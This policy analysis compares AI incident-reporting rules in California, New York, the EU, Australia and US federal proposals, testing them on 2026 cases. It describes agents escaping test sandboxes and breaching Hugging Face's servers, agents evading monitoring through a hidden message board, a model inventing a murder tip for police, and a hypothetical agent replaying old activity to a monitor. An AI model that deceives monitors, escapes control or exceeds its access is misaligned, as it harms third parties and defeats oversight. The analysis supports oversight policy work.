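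"Without undue delay" is vague, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes it more exact. The Code is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The version published in July 2025 gives signatories the following time for a first report, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved:

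| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is close to the staged reporting that Wei and Heim recommend. The deadline for the initial report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer need not report an attack before it knows that the attacker was its own agent.

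Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, and requires reports to go to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. There is no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An escaped test agent would ordinarily raise a question under Article 55, regardless of this delay.

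Providers of general-purpose models have had a duty to report since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

### The White House demand and the federal practices

The US government's strongest language on reporting came in a statement rather than a law. In October the Super Intelligence Force said that notifying others of incidents and repairing the harm were not optional, and called them a critical national security duty. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, one of the fuller accounts, reports that companies were to report any incident immediately, work with the institutions affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public.

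The statement warned that the administration would not tolerate late notice, but it named no penalty. It also did not specify how officials would monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios and Anadolu. A federal body generally needs authority from Congress to impose a reporting duty on private companies, and Merken and Scarcella had found no general reporting duty three weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* therefore overstates the demand by portraying it as the end of voluntary disclosure and the start of mandatory accountability.

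The demand may still change how developers behave, because they have many reasons to avoid angering the federal government. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include misrepresenting a system's safety by concealing known dangers. But a company trying to comply in good faith would not know what counts as an incident. The visa applications that helped prompt the demand did not compromise any government system, so the demand evidently covers more than break-ins and could extend to almost anything embarrassing that a model does.

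Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He wanted a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. The force must send recommendations to the president within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027. Clayton also said that the dialogue with companies should be candid without holding back development, and that the work built on the voluntary accord leading developers signed in September.

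The federal practices published on 16 October are more precise than the demand but have less force. At the reporting stage, an organisation should first meet any existing legal duty, including any obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA come next, followed by any public account. The Vanguard USA notes that the practices also call for preserving model weights and the training or test environment as far as an investigation requires. This makes a later report more useful because investigators can rerun the model in the conditions that produced the behaviour.

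The practices therefore have a much lower threshold for reporting than any of the statutes. For example, a sandbox that was open for a week could lead to a voluntary report to CAISSI even if no agent had left it, but California's law would not require a report.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. One bill would cover attempts to evade human oversight, and another would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

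### Australia's plan

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every "frontier AI" company that wants to operate in the country, including a duty to notify the government of incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with what the government calls significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

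The announcement did not include a draft law. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the open questions: which companies are covered, what counts as a notifiable incident, what "rapidly" means in practice, and how large the penalties will be. The government has not given a start date either.

The best guide to the likely threshold is a review of the OpenAI agents' intrusion at the Medicare portal, which the government released on the same day. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. One of the review's 18 recommendations is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents". If the eventual law follows that wording, developers may have to report some behaviour that breaches no computer system, which California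 requires only in cases of deception. The government has accepted the recommendations, but this is a weak commitment because it has agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, and a parliamentary committee was still taking evidence when the plan appeared.

### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

The table shows how differently these rules would have applied to two incidents had each been in force at the time. Deadlines are counted from the day the developer found out, which was 20 July for the Hugging Face breach and 28 September for the false tip to Philadelphia's police.

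| Regime | Hugging Face breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not reportable, according to state officials (otherwise due 4 August) | Not reportable (otherwise due 13 October) |
| New York | Same definition, so the same doubt (otherwise due 23 July) | Not reportable (otherwise due 1 October) |
| EU | Probably reportable (due 25 July under the Code) | Probably not reportable |
| White House demand | Reportable immediately | Reportable immediately |
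| Federal practices | Control incident, voluntary report | Arguable |
| Australian plan | Probably reportable, deadline unknown | Unknown |

California's provisions on stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control do not apply to the breach because it caused too little harm. The breach involved a cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct described in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody died or was injured, and no public evidence suggests property damage close to $1 billion. A fall in a company's share value would not count, because the act excludes lost equity.

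The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The exception for tests does not clearly help OpenAI, because it designed the exercise to elicit hacking, not deception. As KQED explained, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The agents found an unsanctioned message board, and someone could argue that they used it to get round OpenAI's monitoring. It is doubtful that this was a "deceptive technique", since a hidden channel is not necessarily a lie. The agents' conduct would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is easier to argue when hundreds of agents have just coordinated an attack.

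Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the reporting laws covered the breach. Snow's view matters because his office receives the reports, but it does not bind a court, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. On the facts made public, Snow's view is probably the stronger one, but a developer in a similar situation would be unwise to assume that the deception provision can never apply.

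Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill and later signed the narrower SB 53.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but this does not prove that it had to, since a company may report as a precaution or to keep on good terms with a regulator. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

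The text of the rules supports both parts of that argument. OpenAI's agents compromised part of another company's infrastructure, which fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach and could amount to serious harm to property under the Act. The case for a duty to report would be much weaker without that damage. If the agents had escaped onto the open internet, looked round and stopped, the developer would have lost control of them in the same way, but none of the results listed in the Act would have occurred. The Code's reference to cyberattacks would not clearly make such an incident reportable, because a voluntary code can explain a legal duty but cannot extend it.

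Another difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests. The exclusion gives a developer little protection when it tests a model it already sells in Europe, but if the model is unreleased, the developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply. The AI Office could answer that a test which ends on another company's servers is no longer internal, but the developer would still have an argument for not reporting the incident.

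GovAI observes that even when EU rules require a report, they do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The federal practices apply most clearly. Under them, this was a control incident because nobody had instructed the agents to leave the test, they defeated OpenAI's controls, and their actions were significant on any reasonable reading. The unauthorised messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May might also have qualified, or at least counted as a near miss. If someone at OpenAI had recognised what the team was seeing, a voluntary report at that point could have reached CAISSI about six weeks before the attack.

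OpenAI went public one day after identifying its agents, so none of the deadlines, even New York's 72 hours, would have made its announcement faster. But a reporting duty would have given officials a right to the report instead of leaving disclosure to OpenAI's choice. It would also have applied to a developer whose victim had not already gone public.

### The false police tip under each regime

The false tip does not meet California's reporting test. Nobody was hurt, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not include false witness reports among the crimes it lists. The deception provision does not apply either, because it covers only deception of the developer, and the model deceived the police. This is a strange result for a rule about dishonest models, but it follows from the statute's focus on loss of control.

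An even simpler reason may be that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trained with too little computing power to be covered. It is the small, cheap member of its family. If Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models that fall short of that category. A duty based on computing power can miss a small model that has been given access to live websites, even though a small model can fill in a form as well as a large one.

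New York's definition leads to the same answer, and the EU's probably does too. A police spam filter caught the tip before investigators read it, so the tip caused no serious harm to health, property or infrastructure. If detectives had acted on it and arrested an innocent person in an EU country, the EU's provision on fundamental rights might have applied, even though the model's conduct would have been the same.

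Under the federal practices, the tip probably breached an implicit policy, though not an explicit one. Anthropic's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, but it is hard to believe that any operator would have allowed the model to invent evidence about a murder. Whether the breach was "significant" depends on criteria that each company sets for itself, and Anthropic considered the case minor.

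The White House demand covers the tip, which was one of the incidents that prompted it. Anthropic took 9 days to tell the police and 11 to tell the White House, so neither report was "immediate". But Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline if it had applied.

OpenAI's proposal for California would not close this gap. According to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording is clearly modelled on the Hugging Face breach. It would not cover the false tip, which was submitted through a public police form and so bypassed no security controls and exposed no confidential information. The proposal as quoted also concerns monitoring, which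 would help developers detect incidents sooner but would not in itself oblige them to report what they found.

Even if the tip had met the reporting thresholds in California or the EU, Anthropic would have been required to tell Cal OES or the AI Office, not Philadelphia's police. Of the rules and demands now in effect, only the White House's demand asks developers to deal directly with whoever their models have affected, and it has no stated penalty.

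## The case for early reporting that includes near misses

Supporters of early reporting think that rules like California's require reports too late, because they depend mostly on death, injury or enormous damage. They want developers to report within days whenever a control fails or a model tries to get round one, even if luck prevented any harm. They expect this to be little work for developers, because the first notice can be short and developers can add to it later.

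### Harm as a late signal

An agent usually takes several steps before it harms anyone. It finds a gap in its sandbox, tests it, gets out and then reaches something valuable. A rule triggered by harm requires no report until the end of that sequence.

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages that had hurt nobody, so a rule based on harm would not have applied to them. A lower reporting threshold would have given an outside body the chance to ask about the messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That might not have prevented the attack, because the outside body would have had to recognise the importance of something that OpenAI did not escalate.

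Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which implies that severe failures are inevitable over time in systems as complex as general-purpose AI. If that is right, near misses offer a chance to learn about a severe failure before it happens. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to review single cases and to analyse many cases together.

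Early reporting can also help preserve evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident afterwards, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. A developer that must report a near miss has a reason to save the records while they still exist.

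### Patterns across companies

Suppose four developers each catch an agent using a password found on a public website. Each might treat this as an oddity of its own training, but anyone who received all four reports would suspect a common cause. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes this problem in current practice, where companies often investigate incidents internally and don't share what they learn. Anthropic's experience in July supports this, since the company searched its own records only after OpenAI had announced an attack.

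The working group's draft scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that enters a third party's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90. SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend security controls to everyone.

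The scheme is voluntary, so a company with an embarrassing record could stay out. It also offers no formal legal protection to companies that join. Its organisers are relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information about threats.

People other than developers also hold useful evidence. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Similarly, the owner of a website that an agent entered could add to a developer's report.

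### GovAI's recommendations

Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules when the 2026 incidents came to light, but the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers' own announcements. In the September 2026 GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara concludes from this that the rules have gaps, both in revealing incidents and in helping others learn from them.

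Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would widen the duty to report to cover near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use. The others concern what developers and officials do before and after a report. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It thinks the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. They also depended on developers' consent. METR, for example, could examine Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed.

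GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, it reported that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI established only four days later that the agents were probably its own.

The remaining proposals are to specify what data developers must preserve, to test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan repairs. Someone would check that developers had made the repairs, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

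A wider duty to report would not have led developers to detect more incidents. Anthropic's January intrusion went undetected for at least six months, so the company could not have reported it during that time under any threshold. Attribution and preserved data are more likely to shorten such delays, because they would let a victim trace an agent back to its developer.

### The Moran bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would turn much of this position into federal law. It would apply to developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as a possible significant risk to national security or public safety. They would have to report:

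- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could give serious help to cyberattacks on important systems;
- a model's unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for security or safety;
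- capabilities that could give serious help to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- near misses involving any of these;
- anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation.

Several of these triggers are capabilities, so a developer could have to file a report because of what its model can do, before the model has done it.

The bill exempts behaviour that researchers elicit in a test designed for the purpose, but more narrowly than California does. The exemption applies only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. A blackmail experiment on a model that customers already use might therefore be reportable.

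The bill would give a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, and less if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If the bill had been law in May and the OpenAI team's knowledge had counted as the company's, a report on the unauthorised messages might have been due in early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The developer would have to update its report as it learned more, and each report would have to include the date of discovery so officials could measure the notice gap.

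The Secretary would have 48 hours to send ten congressional leaders and committee chairs any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. According to Moran's press release, which the Gladewater Mirror carried, this 48-hour notice covers evidence that a model can improve itself. The bill's text covers such evidence only if it presents an imminent or ongoing risk. The bill also sets a 30-day limit for notifying Congress, but as drafted the limit appears to apply to supplemental reports. Congress might therefore not hear about a less urgent case until the developer filed a supplemental report.

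Penalties run up to $2 million per violation, and each day of delay counts as a separate violation. In return, the bill restricts the use of reports against the companies that file them.

LegiScan lists Moran as the only sponsor of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has a 72-hour reporting deadline and four reporting triggers, three of which can apply without any harm.

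### Tying incidents to a developer's own claims

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would have developers notify government within 24 hours of any event that weakens their safety claims. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. The developer might claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and support this with narrower claims that particular kinds of attacker could not use it for particular kinds of attack. If a user later got the system to help with one of those attacks, this would weaken the claim and count as an incident, even if the attack failed.

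The 24-hour notice would let a government agency coordinate an emergency response if needed. The agency could then investigate, with extensive access to test the system, some access to its internal workings, and the relevant documents. If one company reported a near miss, the agency could also order all relevant developers to strengthen their security, including competitors that had reported nothing.

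Ortega defends the design by comparing it with American incident regimes for civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, fields where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months. He argues that these regimes define incidents clearly and include near misses or early signs of harm. In 2025 he thought AI systems probably did not yet pose comparable threats, but he wanted governments to prepare for them.

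The proposal applies only after a system's public release. It would not cover a model that escapes during training, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well.

### How a staged report works

A hypothetical case shows what a developer could report at 24 hours, 7 days and 60 days. An AI agent is repairing software during training when it finds a water company's password in a public file. It tries to use the password to log in to the company's maintenance system and fails only because the company changed it a week earlier. An engineer finds the attempt in the logs.

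| Time since discovery | What the developer knows | What it does not know | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | One agent tried to enter an outside system and failed. The developer has stopped the run and saved the logs. | Whether other agents did the same, and how the agent reached the internet | Warn the water company and look for similar reports |
| 7 days | Eleven other agents tried passwords they had found online, and one entered a retailer's server. A network filter had failed after an update. | Why so many agents did this | Check that the retailer knows, and alert other users of the filter |
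| 60 days | Training had rewarded finished tasks, however the agents gained access. The developer has repaired the filter and changed the rewards. | Whether the behaviour will return in other tasks | Share the cause and the repair, or investigate further |

This looked like a near miss at 24 hours but had proved to be an intrusion by the seventh day. Supporters of early reporting can therefore argue that some apparent near misses are incidents the developer doesn't yet understand. The first report would fit in a paragraph, and the developer ought to do the laborious part, searching the other logs, anyway.

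A hurried report can also be wrong about causes, as Anthropic found with its July account. Developers should therefore limit the first notice to events, times and systems, and leave the model's motives for a supplement. The Moran bill would allow this, because a report would only have to include what the developer knows at the time. But we can infer little from one easy report about how much work it would take to write and read thousands.

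### Covering more than frontier models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their response to New York's new law, Matias and Zhang (2026) of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that reporting rules should cover more than the developers of the largest models. They object to thresholds based on computing power and would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where it is deployed and what tools it can use. These criteria would suit the false tip to Philadelphia's police, which came from a small model with access to live web pages.

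Matias and Zhang also point to models that anyone can download. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads between devices) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The original developer cannot watch what a downloaded model does on someone else's computer, so Matias and Zhang want reporting along the whole chain from the developer to the organisation that deploys the model. They add that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Records kept outside the model's control would then be better evidence than the model's own explanation of an event.

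This is a good argument for including powerful agents built on small models. It is harder to apply to every business that installs an agent, since many have no safety team and keep few logs. Matias and Zhang recognise that the effort of reporting matters, and propose infrastructure to reduce it.

### Mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels

Wei and Heim give policymakers seven design choices for a reporting system. The table applies them to the Moran bill and the SAFE draft.

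| Choice | Options | Moran bill | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Mainly informing government so that it can act | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers to the Secretary of Commerce | Members to SAFE |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security | Security |
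| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, exposure to a hazard, near misses or harm | Dangerous capabilities onwards | Certain near misses onwards |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential at first |
| Action after a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulation | Sharing within government and with Congress | Analysis and recommended controls |

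The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two require opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to a regulator that may fine it for them. They suggest that a country may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to audits. The law can then set mandatory reporting thresholds for the events that government must know about, and a voluntary channel can collect the rest.

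CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a similar mixture in 2024, along with a channel for the public and an independent investigation agency. Supporters of the mixture disagree about whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. GovAI and Moran would require reports of at least some near misses. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and weapons threats, but keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

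### Would two developers report the same near miss?

Near misses are difficult to define because doing so requires judging what would have happened with different luck. Suppose two developers each discover that a sandbox had an open internet connection for a week, and find from their logs that no agent used it. The first considers an escape foreseeable because it has seen its agents search for such connections in other tests. The second has never looked for this behaviour and considers an escape unlikely.

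The federal practices define a near miss by whether there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, so the first developer would probably report and the second might not. The first developer would then have the worse record, even though it had monitored its agents more carefully.

The Moran bill's near-miss clause is narrower. It covers only incidents that were reasonably likely, threatened national security or public safety, and were averted only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck or a third party's conduct. Both developers could reasonably decide that a quiet week with an open connection does not qualify. If a second filter would have stopped any agent that tried to leave, the clause would not apply, although other companies would want to know why the first control had failed.

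Ortega's definition doesn't require guessing what might have happened, but it depends on what each developer has claimed. A company that claimed its test machines had no internet access would have to report the open connection, while one that claimed only that its monitors would catch an escape might not. Unless someone reviews the claims, a developer could reduce the number of incidents it has to report by claiming less about its safeguards.

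Supporters of early reporting accept that the lack of common standards is a problem. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents, and participants at NIST's workshop wanted consistent terms and common formats. The federal practices supplied definitions in October 2026, but they leave each organisation to set its own severity criteria.

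Proponents can reply that a rule can list events that appear in the logs, so nobody has to judge what might have happened. The SAFE draft moves towards this with the principle that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under that principle, a developer could not avoid a report by arguing that its model believed the target was simulated, which was roughly Anthropic's first explanation for its models' break-ins. The Moran bill's first trigger also covers attempts, so the failed login at the water company would be reportable without any estimate of the damage it might have done.

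A fuller list could include an agent's use of a password that nobody gave it, contact with an address outside its permitted range, and any period when agents ran with a required control off. Both developers would report the open sandbox under the last item. Definitions may also become clearer with use. The Moran bill would require official guidelines within 180 days, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the federal definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

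Such a list would include some trivial events, such as an agent checking the weather on a site it was not permitted to visit. It would also miss failures that nobody had thought to list. The false police tip broke no explicit instruction, so only a person's judgement could have identified it as a problem.

Perfect agreement on what counts as a near miss matters less for learning than for enforcement. A report on an open sandbox is useful even if a competitor would not have reported the same mistake, but it would be unfair to fine a company up to $2 million a day over a judgement that another company could reasonably make differently. A mandatory rule therefore suits near misses that a log can establish, while a voluntary channel is better for those that depend on judgement.

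## The case for reporting only serious, confirmed events

Opponents of low thresholds think the law should require a report only when an event has done serious harm and the developer has had time to confirm what happened. Developers would not have to report near misses. Trade associations have made most of this case in public, and legislators in California and New York accepted much of it.

### How the rules became narrower

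The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the reporting duty in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, vague and unreasonable. When SB 53 followed in 2025, CalChamber and other trade groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and give developers time to investigate. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 outright, warning that companies could face investigation over "assumptions about what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

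By September 2025 legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Among other changes, they limited some kinds of incident to those that had caused harm. The table compares the law as passed with the version in the committee's July 2025 analysis, including the amendments agreed at that stage.

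| Event | July 2025 version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
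| A model first reaches a danger threshold that the developer has set | Reportable | Not reportable |

The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer became aware of an incident. Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), moved the start to when the developer determined that one had occurred. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), pressure from technology companies and others led Hochul to temper the act. One industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

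California therefore limited reporting to more serious events, while New York gave developers more time to confirm an event. A legislature could do either without the other. For example, it could require developers to report only deaths, but to do so as soon as they suspect a model was involved.

### Harm, risk and behaviour

A harm-based threshold depends on actual harm to people, property or services. A risk-based threshold depends on how likely harm was and how serious it could have been. A behaviour-based threshold depends only on the model's conduct.

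Suppose an AI agent is preparing accounts inside the company that developed it, and a monitoring program keeps slowing it down. For six hours, the agent feeds the program a recording of the previous day's activity. The agent finishes the accounts correctly and touches nothing else.

| Threshold | Is it reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | No | Nobody lost anything. |
| Risk-based | It depends | If the agent could have copied the model's weights during those six hours, probably yes. If it could open only the accounts, probably no. |
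| Behaviour-based | Yes | The agent deceived the developer's monitoring. |

California's July wording on deception was behaviour-based and would have covered this agent. The final wording adds a risk-based condition. The EU's definition of a serious incident is harm-based, and the Moran bill's first trigger is behaviour-based.

Outsiders can often check whether harm occurred, since a death or a wrecked database leaves evidence beyond the developer's own files. Risk is the hardest to check because it requires an estimate of what might have happened. Chamber of Progress's complaint about "assumptions" is a good argument against risk-based thresholds but not against behaviour-based ones, because behaviour such as deceiving a monitor is something a model has demonstrably done.

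### Who would judge the reports

A report is useful only if somebody competent reads it, and few people in government can tell a dangerous transcript from an odd one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists government's capacity to assess reports as one of three main challenges for any reporting system. It cites an estimate that CISA's mandatory reporting system for cybersecurity incidents will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. CAISSI, the federal centre that receives voluntary reports on AI agents, has about $10 million a year. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because CISA's system covers critical infrastructure across the economy, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues also think the benefits of CISA's system probably far exceed its cost.

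Anthropic's search for further intrusions gives a better idea of the possible volume. Its first filter, which looked for signs of internet access such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents, which involved seven test runs. If people had done that review at one minute per transcript, it would have taken about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 85 people. Some transcripts would have needed far longer than a minute, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

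A behaviour-based rule would cover far fewer than 9.2 million events, because a web address in a transcript is not misconduct and many tests allow internet access. It would probably cover well over four, because Anthropic was looking for cases as severe as those it already knew about. Its October disclosures of false forms and bypassed restrictions show that there were milder ones.

The agency's workload depends on how many events developers screen out before reporting. A vague rule with a heavy penalty encourages developers to screen out very few, which leads to defensive reporting. The problem would be acute in California because Cal OES must review every report a developer sends.

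### First accounts that turn out wrong

Advocates of waiting also argue that the first account of an incident is often wrong, and that officials who act on it may write rules for a problem that doesn't exist. In *The California Report*'s terms, early reporting reduces the gap between what developers and government know, but this helps little if the developer has misunderstood the incident.

Anthropic's July account is a clear example. In it, the company attributed the problem more to the set-up of the tests than to the models. Before correcting the account in September, it reran Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published harmful code, from various points in the original transcript, altering the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. A legislator who relied on the July account might have concluded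 that better sandboxes would solve the problem, but the September correction also gave reasons to worry about the model.

But the mistake made the incidents sound less worrying than they were, so it was not a false alarm. A policymaker who trusted it would have done too little. A higher harm threshold wouldn't have corrected it, since a developer can misunderstand a fatal accident as easily as a harmless escape. Early errors are, however, a reason to wait before drawing conclusions about causes. The staged reports that Wei and Heim recommend allow this without delaying news of the event itself.

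### Lawyers and engineers

When a company might owe a report, its lawyers have to decide whether it does, and the engineers who understand the event spend time briefing them when they could be repairing the fault. CalChamber and its allies complained that under SB 53 a paperwork error could cost $1 million, that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that it would have no chance to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

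Critics of New York's RAISE Act made a broader version of the same complaint. In a joint letter, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and other signatories warned that the act could divert resources from research and development to compliance (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, 2025). The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, predicted a reporting bureaucracy that would distract from existing work on finding and reducing risks.

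None of these groups measured the hours involved, and much of their criticism was about the safety plans the act would require, which take more work than an incident report. California's report can be a short statement that the developer amends later. If it takes weeks of legal work, that is likely because the developer is unsure whether to file and fears what happens afterwards.

A higher threshold can make that uncertainty worse. Under California's July wording, an engineer could probably have established from the logs that a model had deceived its monitor. Under the final wording, someone must also decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that lawyers will have to interpret. A clear rule about minor events might therefore require less legal work than a vague rule about serious ones.

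The trade groups have a stronger case when it comes to models that anyone can download. The AI Alliance argued that the original RAISE Act could not work for open-source developers, because it would have required them to report unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours. A developer cannot watch every computer that runs a copy of its model. CalChamber's coalition made the same point about incidents at companies that adapt a model for their own products.

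### When careful developers look worse

A duty to report what a developer discovers falls most heavily on the developers that look hardest. Suppose that agents at each of two companies evade a control 40 times in a year. One company monitors closely and catches 36 of these events, while the other catches four. Under a behaviour-based rule, the careful company files nine times as many reports, although the agents behaved equally badly. If the rule is vague, the careful company has also made 36 judgements that a regulator could dispute. The careless company has broken no reporting rule by missing 36 events, because it never discovered them.

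A broader reporting duty gives a company a reason to monitor less, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that every reporting duty begins when a company learns of an event, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it can be to find out. Almost no other developer could have run a search on that scale.

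Supporters of a high threshold expect it to reduce the unfairness, because serious harm tends to be discovered even if the developer isn't looking for it. This is true of deaths and large outages, but was less true of the harm in 2026. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and Philadelphia's police did not know about the false tip. If the law had covered such intrusions, Anthropic would still have created its own reporting duties by searching.

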